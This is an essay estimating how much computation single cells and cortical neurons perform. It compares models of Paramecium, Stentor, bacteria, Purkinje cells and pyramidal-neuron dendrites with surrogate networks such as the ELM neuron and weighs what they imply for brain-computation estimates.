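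*Paramecium* is a more demanding test because its behaviour depends on electrical events that last milliseconds. In *An electrophysiological and kinematic model of Paramecium, the “swimming neuron”*, Elices, Kulkarni and colleagues (2023) recorded from cells held still against a filter and fitted equations to their spikes. The model has one voltage for the whole cell, a calcium concentration and a few currents through ion channels. When the voltage rises, calcium enters the cilia. At a concentration of about one micromolar, the cilia reverse and the cell swims backwards. As the concentration falls, some cilia switch back before others, which turns the cell in a new direction. The equations reduce the effect of about 4,000 cilia to three numbers: the swimming speed, the spinning speed and the tilt of the axis the cell spins around.

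That was enough for simulated cells to back away from obstacles, follow a gradient and gather where other cells had released carbon dioxide. Elices and colleagues ran 100 of them at a time. If each time step takes 100 operations and there are 10,000 steps per second, simulating one cell takes about a million FLOP/s. This is far more than habituation requires, almost entirely because the voltage changes so fast that the simulation needs many steps per second.

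Simulating a cell's molecules, rather than just its behaviour, takes a lot of computation. In *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026) modelled the whole 100-minute life cycle of JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium that biologists have stripped down to about 500 genes. The simulation covers its metabolism, the copying and reading of its genes, its growth and division, all in three dimensions. According to QCB, the University of Illinois centre whose researchers led the project, 50 simulations took 15,000 hours on graphics processors (GPUs), or 300 hours each. If a GPU performs 10¹³ operations per second, simulating each second of the bacterium's life took about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP.

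Hameroff's figure for a neuron is 10¹⁵ operations per second. If the computing needed to simulate a cell's molecules were the right measure, a bacterium that does little except grow and divide would need twice as much. An older model of a similar bacterium, *Mycoplasma genitalium*, used far less computing. It divided the cell's workings into 28 modules and updated each once a second. According to *Genome-Scale Reconstruction of Microbial Dynamic Phenotype*, simulating one cell division took ten hours on 128 processor cores, about as long as the real bacterium takes to divide. At 10¹⁰ operations per second per core, that comes to roughly 10¹² FLOP/s. The two bacteria have similar numbers of genes, so the thousandfold reduction came from a coarser description.

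| Model | What it reproduces | Rough cost in FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Two leaky integrators | Habituation and faster relearning | 0.2 |
| Table of 32 gait states | Order of leg movements in *Euplotes* | 1,000–2,000 |
| Electrical model of *Paramecium* | Avoiding obstacles, following gradients | 10⁶ |
| 28-module model of *M. genitalium* | Growth and division | 10¹² |
| 3D molecular model of JCVI-syn3A | Growth and division in molecular detail | 2 × 10¹⁵ |

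The models that need little computation cover only one or two behaviours each, and nobody has a program that does everything a *Stentor* does. A complete program would certainly need more computation, but to get from a million FLOP/s to 10¹⁵, a cell would need a billion abilities that each take as much computation to model as a *Paramecium*'s swimming. These models were also built after the fact, and a real cell has to run on real chemistry, which matters a lot to anyone who wants to emulate a cell molecule by molecule. But neither point makes the behaviour evidence of heavy computation.

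### From a pond organism to a neuron

Even if free-living cells did compute a great deal, neurons might not. Neurons are much smaller. A *Paramecium* is about 120 micrometres long and 35 wide, with a volume of roughly 77,000 cubic micrometres. The body of a typical mammalian neuron is perhaps 15 micrometres across and has a volume of less than 2,000 cubic micrometres, although its branches add a good deal. Worm neurons are only about 3 micrometres across. A *Paramecium* also has to find food, escape predators, mate and divide. The body supplies a neuron with nutrients, and a neuron usually never divides again, so it doesn't need many of the abilities that keep a *Paramecium* alive.

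Speed is a bigger problem. A molecule that drifts at random takes about L²/6D seconds to cover a distance L, where D measures how quickly it diffuses. For a protein inside a cell, D is around 10 square micrometres per second, so the protein would take about four minutes to drift the length of a *Paramecium* and about four seconds to cross the body of a neuron. A spike is over in a millisecond or two. Proteins that have to cross the cell are too slow to affect decisions made at that speed, though they can change how the cell responds later. Chemistry within a micrometre of a synapse is faster, because a protein can diffuse that far in around 17 milliseconds.

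Slow processes need few updates, so the hidden machinery could raise the estimates by orders of magnitude only if it were extensive and fast, or if it had a huge number of slow parts that all matter.

The reactions inside a neuron would also have to affect something outside the cell. A *Paramecium* acts on the world by swimming, and most neurons in a mammal's brain act on it by firing spikes and releasing chemicals. A model of the brain's behaviour can leave out any reaction that never alters either of these, now or later. A neuron could still compute a lot, because even a yes-or-no answer can take a lot of computation to reach. Since only the effects outside the cell matter to such a model, researchers can record a neuron's inputs and outputs and find how complicated a program has to be to produce one from the other.

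The comparison with *Paramecium* could also make neurons look too simple. The voltage is practically the same everywhere in a *Paramecium*, so a model can ignore its shape. In a neuron with long dendrites, the voltage varies from branch to branch, and the branches may do some computing of their own.

### The machinery they share

Neurons and pond organisms share many molecules. The strongest evidence that they use them in similar ways to learn is in *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus*, which Deepa Rajan, Wallace Marshall and colleagues published in *Current Biology* in 2026. They first gave *Stentor* cycloheximide and puromycin, drugs that stop a cell from making new proteins. These drugs tend to prevent lasting memories in animals, but they made *Stentor* habituate faster and stay habituated for longer.

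Rajan and colleagues think a cell habituates by inactivating the touch receptors on its surface, and recovers by making new proteins. If so, a cell that can't make proteins would lose sensitivity faster and take longer to regain it. This is a better explanation than the one in Neuroscience News' *How a Brainless Organism Learns Using Neuron-Like Machinery*, which speculates that the cells put the energy they saved into learning.

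In the leaky integrator, this amounts to raising a, the fraction of the memory that survives each minute, and that one change accounts for both effects of the drugs. If a goes from 0.8 to 0.9, the chance of contracting at the fifth tap drops from 31 to 25 per cent. Ten minutes later, it has recovered to only 61 per cent, instead of 95.

In the group's earlier model, the cell switched between a responsive and an unresponsive state. Marshall explains in *Learning sans neurons in a unicellular organism* that this model could not account for several features of recovery. The receptor model that replaced it has two timescales, because cells take in and recycle receptors quickly but destroy and replace them slowly.

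The team also looked for the proteins involved in this learning. Relatives of CaMKII, an enzyme that neurons use to strengthen synapses, were among the proteins that changed as the cells learned and forgot. Calcium activates CaMKII, which then attaches chemical tags to other proteins. KN-93, a drug that blocks CaMKII, made *Stentor* habituate more slowly and less completely, much as it impairs learning in animals. Extra calcium in the water improved learning. When a cell divided, its daughters kept the memory, which makes sense if the memory is spread across receptors all over the cell's surface.

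CaMKII's role in *Stentor*'s learning is not certain, because KN-93 also blocks some calcium channels, which could explain the drug's effect, and the surveys of proteins and genes were exploratory. But suppose that *Stentor* and neurons do learn with the same enzyme. CaMKII changes how strongly a synapse responds in a neuron, and probably how strongly the cell responds to touch in *Stentor*. An artificial neuron already represents the strength of each synapse with one number, the weight. If synapses keep a fast and a slow memory, as *Stentor* seems to, a model would need two or three numbers per synapse, which would increase the computing resources required by a small factor.

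Cells with little behaviour to control also have this machinery. In *Optogenetically induced cellular habituation in non-neuronal cells*, Bonzanni, Rouleau and colleagues (2020) engineered human kidney cells to respond to light and found that their electrical response to repeated flashes declined, then recovered when the flashes stopped.

### Memory inside neurons

A much better argument for hidden computation concerns neurons themselves. In *Memory and the Computational Brain* (2009), the psychologist Randy Gallistel and Adam Philip King argue that animals such as desert ants and jays store quantities and later do arithmetic with them. A desert ant that has wandered in search of food can run almost straight back to its nest, so it must have kept a running total of distances and directions. Jays remember what food they hid, where, and how long ago. A synapse seems a bad place to store a quantity,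 because its strength reflects many experiences at once and there is no obvious way to read any one of them back. Molecules such as DNA and RNA store information compactly and reliably, and every neuron has the equipment to handle them. Gallistel therefore suspects that memories are stored in molecules inside neurons.

The best evidence for something like this comes from Purkinje cells, the large output neurons of the cerebellar cortex. If a tone regularly comes a fraction of a second before a puff of air to the eye, an animal learns to blink just in time. Its Purkinje cells learn to pause their firing at the right moment, which triggers the blink. In the standard explanation, other neurons become active in sequence after the tone, and the Purkinje cell only has to learn which of them are active when the puff is due, so it does not keep time itself.

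In *Memory trace and timing mechanism localized to cerebellar Purkinje cells* (2014), Johansson, Jirenhed and colleagues tested this in ferrets. They replaced the tone with direct electrical stimulation of the parallel fibres, which carry signals to the Purkinje cells, so that the cells received a steady input with no pattern from which to tell the time. They replaced the puff with stimulation of another input, the climbing fibres. The cells still learned to pause at the right time, hundreds of milliseconds after the parallel-fibre stimulation began, and kept doing so when a drug blocked the inhibitory neurons nearby. Johansson and colleagues concluded that the timer is inside the Purkinje cell.

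If they are right, a weighted sum that keeps no memory of its inputs after each update is a poor model of this neuron. But the experiment took place in a living brain, so it couldn't block every other route by which timing signals might have reached the cell. A cell can also keep time without storing a number. Fiala, Grossberg and Bullock had already shown in a 1996 model that slow chemical reactions in a Purkinje cell, triggered by its inputs, could produce well-timed pauses. Nobody has found a molecule that neurons use to store an interval and later retrieve it. In 2018 Bédécarrats and colleagues made sea slugs more sensitive to touch by injecting them with RNA from trained slugs, but a general rise in sensitivity is much less specific than a stored distance or duration.

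Gallistel's theory is mainly about storage, so it would also change the computing estimates less than it might seem. A large memory needs few operations if the cell seldom reads it. A Purkinje cell might have 100,000 parallel-fibre synapses that each receive one signal a second. At two operations per signal, a simple model of the cell needs 200,000 FLOP/s. A timer that adds one and checks the total every millisecond would add 2,000 FLOP/s, or 1 per cent.

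The answer changes if every synapse has its own timer, because each signal might then set off 300 milliseconds of counting. That would take 600 operations instead of two, so simulating the cell would take about 300 times as many operations. A program could avoid most of this by recording when each pause is due and checking only then, which would take about two extra operations per signal. Johansson and colleagues measured the response of whole cells to a bundle of fibres, so their results don't show how many separate intervals one cell can hold. Later work from the same laboratory found that a Purkinje cell can learn several pauses in sequence, which suggests that it can hold more than one interval.

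Single cells do behave in complex ways, but this is weak evidence that they do a lot of computation. The complex behaviours that researchers have modelled all take very little, up to about a million FLOP/s for a swimming *Paramecium*. Neurons share much of the machinery behind such behaviours, and Purkinje cells may use theirs to keep time, which supports the modest conclusion that a real neuron is more than a weighted sum. Single-cell behaviour doesn't support the stronger conclusion that brains need orders of magnitude more computing than the usual estimates, which would have to be based on measurements of neurons.

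## What a cortical neuron can compute

The best evidence that biological neurons do more than artificial ones comes from pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex. Each has a roughly pyramid-shaped cell body and a tree of dendrites with thousands of synapses. The effect of a signal depends on which branch it reaches and what else is happening there, whereas in an artificial neuron it makes no difference where a signal arrives.

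### How a branch amplifies its inputs

Most excitatory synapses in the cortex release glutamate, which acts on two kinds of receptor. AMPA receptors open when glutamate binds to them and let in a brief pulse of positive ions. NMDA receptors need glutamate too, but at a resting voltage of about −70 millivolts (mV), magnesium ions plug most of them. As the voltage rises, the magnesium comes loose and current flows. The standard formula for the unplugged share, B, is:

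B = 1 / (1 + (M/3.57)·e^(−0.062V))

V is the voltage in mV and M is the magnesium concentration in millimolar. When M is 1, B is 4 per cent at −70 mV, 23 per cent at −40 mV and 51 per cent at −20 mV. The force that drives ions into the cell weakens as the voltage rises, but at first the unblocking of channels more than makes up for this, so the current at −40 mV is about three times that at −70 mV.

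When many synapses close together on a thin branch receive signals within a few milliseconds, their AMPA receptors raise the voltage of the branch, which unplugs some of the NMDA receptors. Current through these receptors raises the voltage further and unplugs more of them. If enough synapses are active, this produces an NMDA spike, a large local rise in voltage that can last for tens of milliseconds. If the same signals are spread across many branches, no branch produces an NMDA spike.

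*A synaptic learning rule for exploiting nonlinear dendritic computation* (Bicknell and Häusser, 2021) compared three versions of a simulated mouse neuron. In the version with normal NMDA receptors, enough inputs to one branch together had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. When the NMDA receptors no longer responded to voltage, the combined effect was smaller than the sum, because each input reduced the driving force for the others. When all the synapses were on the cell body, as a point neuron assumes, the combined effect equalled the sum.

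Many synapses may have to be active together to set off this amplification. In *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues simulated a human neuron that needed about 35 on the same branch. When they gave that branch rat synapses instead, its response was still linear with just under 50 synapses active together.

### A neuron as a network of branches

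A branch with its own threshold is rather like an artificial neuron. Panayiota Poirazi, Terrence Brannon and Bartlett Mel put this idea into a formula in *Pyramidal Neuron as Two-Layer Neural Network* (2003):

y = g(Σⱼ αⱼ·s(Σᵢ wᵢⱼxᵢⱼ))

Here xᵢⱼ is the i-th input to branch j, and wᵢⱼ is its weight. Each branch adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum through an S-shaped function, s. The cell body multiplies each branch's output by a weight, αⱼ, adds up the products and applies a final function, g, to get the firing rate, y.

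Poirazi and colleagues tested the formula on a compartmental model of a pyramidal neuron from the hippocampus, a region important for memory. Such a model divides a neuron into many electrically coupled pieces, each with its own ion channels. The formula predicted the model's firing rate well when each of the neuron's several dozen thin end branches counted as one unit. A year later, Polsky, Mel and Schiller found the same pattern in slices of rat cortex. Two inputs close together on one branch could produce a response larger than the sum of their separate effects, while the effects of inputs to different branches added up normally.

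Giving each branch its own weight and S-shaped function makes the neuron more powerful but adds little computation. A neuron with 10,000 synapses has 10,000 input weights in either case, and these take about 20,000 FLOP per update. Forty branches add 40 weights and 40 S-shaped functions, which take a few hundred FLOP.

### The XOR problem

The standard example of a function a single artificial neuron can't compute is XOR ("exclusive or"), which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is on and 0 otherwise.

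An artificial neuron that fires when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b > 0 cannot compute exclusive or (XOR), which requires it to fire only when exactly one of its two inputs is on. It must not fire when both inputs are off, so b can't be positive. It must fire for either input alone, so w₁ + b and w₂ + b must both be positive, and so must their sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2b. Since b is zero or negative, w₁ + w₂ + b must be positive too, so the neuron also fires when both inputs are on. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a proof of this limitation in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. According to Quanta Magazine's *Hidden Computational Power Found in the Arms of Neurons*, many computer scientists blamed it for the slump in neural network research that followed.

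Two branches solve the problem if each input excites a different branch and inhibits the other. In the table, each branch passes on its excitation minus its inhibition, or zero if the result is negative, and the cell fires if the two branches' total is above 0.5.

| x₁ | x₂ | Branch A: max(0, x₁ − x₂) | Branch B: max(0, x₂ − x₁) | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
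| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Unipolar Neuron Networks Trained by Recirculation for Reward-Based Continual Learning* (2026) works through a more realistic version, in which inhibition lets current leak out of a branch instead of subtracting from the input. Each input has an excitatory synapse of weight 2 on its own branch and an inhibitory synapse of weight 6 on the other. The activation that drives the neuron's output is 0.089 if one input is on and 0.069 if both are, so a threshold of 0.08 gives XOR. The neuron doesn't need NMDA receptors for this, but the margin is so small that a little noise could spoil the result.

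NMDA receptors help with a related problem called feature binding. A neuron might need to fire for a red circle or a blue square, but not for a red square or a blue circle. The two wanted objects together contain the same four features as the two unwanted ones, so the total weight of each pair is equal, and a point neuron can't put both wanted objects above its threshold and both unwanted ones below it. A neuron with branches can if the synapses for "red" and "circle" are on one branch and those for "blue" and "square" are on another. A red circle then sends all its signals to one branch and triggers an NMDA spike, while a red square splits them between two branches and doesn't.

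Bicknell and Häusser gave their simulated neuron a problem of this kind. They placed 800 excitatory and 200 inhibitory synapses at random, rather than to suit the problem, and a learning rule adjusted their strengths until the neuron could do the task. The rule estimated each synapse's effect on the cell body using only the time the synapse was active and the voltage at that spot. These estimates accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in the synapses' influence. A real synapse could plausibly have access to both quantities. But the neuron also needed a signal indicating when it should have fired, and it isn't clear where a neuron in the brain would get one.

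### A single dendrite that responds less to more input

In the two-layer formula, more input never lowers the output of a branch. *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons* (Gidon, Zolnik and colleagues, 2020) describes dendrites that break this rule. The researchers injected current into the dendrites of large pyramidal neurons in layers 2 and 3 of the cortex's six layers, using slices of human cortex that surgeons had removed from patients. The dendrites produced fast spikes that depended on calcium. These spikes were largest when the current was just strong enough to trigger them, and they shrank as the current increased.

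A dendrite like this can compute XOR without inhibition, because one input sets off a large spike and two together suppress it. Poirazi and her colleague Athanasia Papoutsi built a model of the recorded neurons in which this happened. In a later master's thesis, Soursou explored when such a dendrite might compute other logical functions.

The falling response was measured in human tissue, but the XOR result comes from the model. Nobody has seen a human neuron compute XOR on two separate signals from other neurons. Matthew Larkum, who led the research, acknowledged in a news release republished by ECN Berlin that information was missing about "how they operate when the whole brain is active". In Quanta, Poirazi asked why a neuron would need a more complicated way to compute XOR, since she already knew that two ordinary dendrites could do it together.

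### Imitating a neuron with a deep network

Being able to compute a particular function, such as XOR, doesn't show how complicated a neuron is overall. One way to find out is to train an artificial network, called a surrogate network, to produce the same output as the neuron from the same input, and see how big the network has to be. The best-known study of this kind is *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), by David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London of the Hebrew University.

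Beniaguev and colleagues simulated a rat's layer 5 pyramidal cell, which is large enough for its dendrites to span the full depth of the cortex. The compartmental model came from *Models of Neocortical Layer 5b Pyramidal Cells* (2011), in which Hay, Hill and colleagues adjusted the ion channels to match recordings from the cell bodies and dendrites of neurons in adult rats. Beniaguev's group gave the model nearly 1,300 synapses, fed them random trains of spikes at varying rates, and recorded the cell's voltage and spikes every millisecond. They then trained artificial networks on part of the data and tested them on the rest. The networks were temporally convolutional, so each unit took its input from a stretch of recent activity in the layer below.

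The size of the network depended heavily on the neuron model:

| Neuron model | Artificial network that imitated it well |
|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire point neuron | One hidden unit |
| Layer 5 pyramidal cell without NMDA receptors | One hidden layer |
| Layer 5 pyramidal cell with NMDA receptors | Five to eight layers |

Without NMDA receptors (second row), the simulated cell was much easier to imitate, even though it still had its full tree of dendrites and the ion channels in them. A neuron's shape makes it very complicated mainly in combination with receptors that amplify the activity of nearby synapses.

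The study is also the source of the popular claim that one biological neuron equals about 1,000 artificial ones. The 2020 preprint used a seven-layer network, and Nautilus' *Why AI Lags Behind the Human Brain in Computational Power* reports that each layer had 128 units. That makes 896 units, which people round up to 1,000.

This number is the size of one network that imitated the simulated cell, and other researchers have since imitated the same cell with much smaller networks. The number also doesn't measure computation, because a unit in this network takes in many values from several moments in time and so can need far more operations than a simple unit with a few inputs.

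The target was also a model, which Neuroscience News' *Single Neurons Might Behave as Networks* describes as a set of differential equations. If the equations leave out something that real neurons do, the surrogate leaves it out too. If they exaggerate the effect of NMDA receptors, or if a brain seldom produces inputs like the random ones in the study, a real neuron could be easier to imitate than the model.

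Beniaguev and colleagues measured how well a network predicted spikes by the "area under the curve", or AUC, which is the chance that the network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike than to one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Their network reached about 0.99, which is very good but leaves room for errors because spikes are rare. In a neuron that fires once a second, 999 out of every 1,000 milliseconds are silent. If a network wrongly predicted a spike in just 0.2 per cent of those silent milliseconds, it would produce about two false spikes for every real one.

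### Human and rat neurons

In July 2026 the same laboratory published a comparison of human and rat neurons in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The university's announcement, Steigman's *The Secret of Human Intelligence...* (2026), presents the greater complexity of human neurons as a possible explanation for human intelligence.

The earlier preprint by Aizenbud and colleagues sets out the method. They turned the surrogate approach around by fixing the size of the network and measuring how badly it did. Every neuron got a network of three layers with 128 units each, trained on 10,000 ten-second simulations. They then converted the network's AUC into a Functional Complexity Index:

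FCI = log₁₀(1000·(1 − AUC)) / 2

An AUC of 0.999 gives an index of 0, and an AUC of 0.9 gives 1. The 12 human neurons, from all the layers that contain pyramidal cells, averaged 0.38, while the 12 rat neurons averaged 0.22. Neurons with a larger total dendrite area scored higher, and dendrite area accounted for 74 per cent of the variation between cells. When the team gave the human neurons rat synapses, most of the difference between the species' scores disappeared. Human synapses made a neuron harder to imitate because they had both stronger currents and NMDA receptors that opened more steeply with voltage. Neither difference had much effect alone.

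The index exaggerates the gap. The two averages correspond to an AUC of about 0.994 for human neurons and 0.997 for rat neurons. The same three-layer network imitated both kinds rather well, though its error was about twice as large for human cells. This is consistent with the earlier need for five to eight layers, because the simulations were different. The new ones had voltage-sensitive sodium and potassium channels only in the cell body and axon, so their dendrites could not produce the calcium spikes that Gidon and colleagues had found.

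Aizenbud and colleagues acknowledge that the values depend on the network they chose, although the ranking of the neurons hardly changed when they tried networks with two or seven layers. Another weak point is the synapse settings, which came from earlier work on human neurons. They cite a 2022 study that seems to be contrary evidence, since it found that human layer 2/3 neurons need a lot of input to produce an NMDA spike. Steigman says that human neurons are more complex than those of "other mammals", but Aizenbud and colleagues compared them only with rat neurons.

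### Training a single neuron to do a task

A function can be hard to imitate without being useful. A table of random answers is one example. So it matters whether a neuron can use its complexity to solve problems.

*What can a neuron compute*, a June 2026 preprint from the Hebrew University, tests this with a method called TwinProp. The researchers start with a detailed model of a rat's layer 5 pyramidal cell and train a deep network to be its "digital twin", accurate to the millisecond. The twin lets them use backpropagation, the standard way of training artificial networks. Backpropagation works out how a small change to each setting would affect the error and adjusts all the settings to reduce it. Here the settings are the strengths of the neuron's synapses and their positions on the dendrites.

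After this training, the simulated neuron classified natural images and sounds far more accurately than a perceptron (a single artificial neuron with a threshold) or a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron (a leaky integrator that fires a spike when its total reaches a threshold). The simulated neuron also solved XOR, random logical functions and 10-bit parity. It did much worse when the researchers removed the NMDA receptors or collapsed the dendritic tree, which suggests that it was using its branches to combine inputs.

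Parity is a good test because it has an exact answer. The neuron receives ten inputs, each on or off, and its output must indicate whether an odd number are on. There are 1,024 possible patterns, and changing any one input always changes the answer. The best possible perceptron classifies 638 of the patterns correctly, or 62 per cent, so a neuron that solves the problem must compute something well beyond a weighted sum.

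But a small artificial network can also solve parity. Ten hidden units are enough if the first fires when at least one input is on, the second when at least two are on, and so on up to ten. An output unit then adds the first unit's output, subtracts the second's, adds the third's and keeps alternating. The total is 1 if the number of active inputs is odd and 0 if it is even. This network needs only 11 artificial neurons rather than 1,000, so solving parity shows that a pyramidal neuron can match a small network, but not that it can match one as large as its surrogate.

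The training also gave the neuron advantages that a living one may not have. Backpropagation through a digital twin, which the brain doesn't have for its neurons, can adjust every synapse according to its effect on the final result and move synapses to better places. The rule that Bicknell and Häusser used is more realistic because it leaves synapses where they are and relies on local information, but they tested it on a simpler problem.

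Steigman gives telling cats from dogs as an example of what a human cortical neuron can do. Nobody has seen a human neuron learn to do this from raw images. Some neurons respond to particular animals or people, but their inputs have already passed through many other neurons, which may have done most of the processing needed to recognize the animal or person.

### Recordings from living animals

To find out whether neurons use these abilities, researchers have to watch their dendrites in awake animals. Voltage imaging has made this possible, using a fluorescent indicator in the cell's membrane that changes brightness with the voltage. Two studies from 2026 seem at first to disagree.

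The first study, *Voltage dynamics of cortical dendrites in vivo* (Wong-Campos, Park and colleagues, 2026), recorded from several dendrites of the same layer 2/3 neuron in the part of the mouse cortex that receives signals from the whiskers. The branches' voltages mostly rose and fell together, whereas they should often differ if the branches were computing separately. Between branches more than 300 micrometres apart, the correlation was 0.73 under anaesthesia and 0.50 in awake mice. Noise lowers these figures, and Wong-Campos and colleagues estimated that even identical voltages would have given only 0.94 and 0.85. So the branches shared most of their activity under anaesthesia, but had considerably more room for independent activity when the mice were awake.

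There were also brief spikes that stayed in a single dendritic branch. In awake mice, these happened about three times a minute, compared with 77 times a minute for ordinary spikes, which started near the cell body and travelled back into the dendrites. None of the local spikes set off a spike in the cell body.

That is evidence against theories in which the cell body depends on fast spikes from single branches. It is weaker evidence against the idea that branches can work separately, because stimulating one branch with light changed the voltage mainly in that branch. Wong-Campos and colleagues conclude that the branches' voltages usually changed together because the branches were receiving similar inputs, not because their electrical connections forced them to. A task that sent different signals to different branches might have produced a different result.

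Slower events may also matter. When a puff of air moved the whiskers, the voltage stayed high across the dendrites for about 400 milliseconds, which may have helped to drive bursts of spikes. The cause could have been an NMDA spike or continuing input. The event spread broadly across the dendrites instead of staying in one branch, so it seems more likely to strengthen the whole cell's response than to carry out dozens of separate calculations. Most of the recordings came from anaesthetised or quietly awake mice, and dendrites may behave differently in animals performing a task.

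The second study did give mice a task. They moved through a virtual environment and received water at certain places. Noguchi, Terada and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel independent voltage computing along dendrites of CA3 pyramidal neurons*, recorded from place cells in the hippocampus, which fire when the animal is at a particular location. According to UT Southwestern's *Dendrites may be key to learning and memory, study suggests* (2026), the dendrites and cell body generally agreed in familiar surroundings. When the researchers moved the reward, the cell body adjusted quickly, but some dendrites kept their old pattern. In a completely new environment, some dendrites changed first and the cell body caught up later.

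Scientific American's *Neuroscientists have vastly underestimated brain cells' computing power* presents this finding as the first direct evidence in animals that dendrites compute independently. The finding is good evidence that dendrites can be active independently, but that doesn't require independent computation. A branch that only added up its inputs would still keep its old pattern if those inputs came from neurons that still represent the old reward site. Gabrielle Girardeau, a neuroscientist who was not involved, makes a similar point in Mesa (2026), *Dendrites compute independently of cell body*. Neurons in this part of the hippocampus are so densely interconnected that some of the apparent computation in a dendrite could come from the surrounding network.

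To settle this, researchers would have to record both the signals arriving at a branch and its voltage, show that the branch responds to certain combinations in ways a weighted sum can't explain, and show that this changes the neuron's output. Two other studies provide partial evidence. Balind, Lükő and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct types of dendritic Ca2+ spikes in CA3 pyramidal neurons*, link several kinds of calcium spike in dendrites to changes in a neuron's activity as mice navigate. *Highly attenuated dendritic propagation of isolated synaptic potentials in vivo* (2026) reports that single synaptic signals in the mouse cortex fade a lot on their way to the cell body, so a neuron probably needs many of them together, with or without amplification. An analysis of whole populations of neurons, described in Scientific Frontline's *Behold the neuron, a complicated cell with a simple mission*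 (2026), suggests that simple interactions account for most of what neurons do.

Dendrites may matter more for learning than for a neuron's moment-to-moment output. In *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity*, von Hünerbein, Benitez and colleagues (2026) argue that the real advantage of dendrites is that separate compartments let a neuron hold several signals at once. One compartment might hold the neuron's current activity and another a prediction or an error, and both could determine how a synapse changes. They also point out that a network of point neurons could do the same computation as a neuron with dendrites, so showing that a neuron is equivalent to a deep network doesn't show that dendrites are necessary. The mouse recordings fit the learning idea fairly well. Wong-Campos and colleagues found that spikes travelled further back into the dendrites when a neuron's firing was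 speeding up, which could serve as a signal for synapses to change, and that dendrites in the hippocampus sometimes changed before the cell body did. If this is right, a fairly simple model might be enough to predict when a trained neuron fires, and most of the extra computation needed to model dendrites would come when the model also has to learn.

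## When a simple neuron model is good enough

A pyramidal neuron's dendrites can perform computations that a weighted sum can't, at least in brain slices and simulations. Brain modellers also need to know how often dendrites do this, and how much accuracy a model loses by leaving these computations out. Some researchers look for the smallest model that behaves the same way as a detailed neuron model. Others test how well a single artificial neuron predicts recordings of real neurons.

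### How the design of a surrogate network affects its size

The network that Beniaguev and colleagues trained to imitate a simulated layer 5 pyramidal cell had about 10 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) suspected that much of this size was due to the type of network rather than the complexity of the cell.

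Beniaguev's convolutional network kept no memory from one millisecond to the next, so it had to reread earlier input to account for a signal from 50 milliseconds ago. A neuron's voltage carries a trace of recent input that fades over roughly 25 milliseconds. A leaky integrator reproduces this trace with one running total and one decay rate. A unit without memory needs a separate weight for each past millisecond of a synapse's input, and about 115 weights per synapse to cover 99 per cent of the trace. The simulated cell had 1,278 synapses, so one such unit would need about 147,000 weights, while a leaky integrator would need 1,278 weights and the decay rate.

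The Expressive Leaky Memory (ELM) neuron uses this saving. Each synapse has a short-lived trace of its recent spikes. At every time step, a small artificial network with one hidden layer takes these traces and a set of memory units as input and computes how the memory should change. Each memory unit is a leaky integrator that fades at its own rate. A weighted sum of the memory units then gives the probability of a spike. A variant called the Branch-ELM first adds up the signals from neighbouring synapses on the dendrite, so the network receives these branch totals instead of the individual signals.

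Spieler and colleagues trained their models on the same simulated cell, and compared the sizes at which different networks predicted its spikes about as well as the original had:

| Surrogate network | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Convolutional network (Beniaguev and colleagues) | About 10 million |
| LSTM, a standard artificial network with memory | 266,000 |
| ELM neuron | 53,000 |
| Branch-ELM neuron | 8,104 |

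An ordinary artificial neuron with 1,278 inputs has 1,279 parameters. Measured by parameters, the same pyramidal cell is about 7,800 times as complex as this neuron when a convolutional network is used to imitate it, and about six times as complex when a Branch-ELM is used. A surrogate's size is therefore only an upper limit on the complexity needed to match the cell, and a better design can lower it. One version of the Branch-ELM matched the cell with 5,329 parameters.

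A weighted sum is still too simple a model of the cell. The ELM neuron needed between 10 and 20 memory units, and it did much worse without the hidden layer that combines inputs nonlinearly, but simple addition was enough within each branch. This makes the model fairly close to the two-layer formula of Poirazi, Brannon and Mel, with memory added.

Spieler and colleagues grouped the Branch-ELM's inputs using their knowledge of which synapses were neighbours, and its predictions got worse when the grouping ignored this. The ELM neuron's parameters also don't correspond to particular ion channels or receptors, so it can't be used to predict the effect of a drug that blocks one of them.

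Spieler and colleagues also trained the ELM neuron to detect whether a path connected two dots in an image, which it received one pixel at a time. It was right 77 per cent of the time, but it needed about 100,000 parameters and 150 memory units, far more than it needed to imitate the cell. The researchers warn against drawing conclusions about what real neurons can learn, partly because they trained the model with backpropagation.

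### Replacing the dendrites with a few subunits

Even simpler models can do well at predicting a neuron's behaviour under realistic conditions. Ujfalussy, Makara and colleagues (2018), in *Global and Multiplexed Dendritic Computations under In Vivo-like Conditions*, started with a detailed model of a layer 2/3 pyramidal cell with more than 600 excitatory and 200 inhibitory synapses. They adjusted the inputs until the voltage in the dendrites behaved as it does in living animals, then tried to predict the voltage at the cell body using simpler models with 1 to 23 subunits. Each subunit added up its inputs, with some allowance for timing, and most versions then applied an S-shaped function to the sum.

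One subunit, which amounts to a point neuron, explained about 90 per cent of the variance in the voltage, and 23 subunits raised this to 91.5 per cent. In similar tests on a simulated cerebellar granule cell, a small neuron with short dendrites, a single linear subunit explained 95 per cent. A simulated pyramidal cell from the hippocampus needed five subunits to get above 95 per cent, although one explained more than 90.

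This seems to conflict with the strong amplification that experimenters see in slices, but Ujfalussy and colleagues show how both can be true. They made versions of their cell with stronger or weaker NMDA receptors. When they activated up to 40 neighbouring synapses, as an experimenter might in a slice, one version amplified the inputs and another dampened them. When hundreds of synapses all over the cell received lifelike input, the same versions responded almost identically, apart from a slight constant shift in voltage.

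The NMDA receptors still made each excitatory input larger and longer-lasting, but a weighted sum can represent that with larger weights and slower decay. So even when a neuron depends heavily on a complicated mechanism, a modeller may only need to set a few parameters to represent it.

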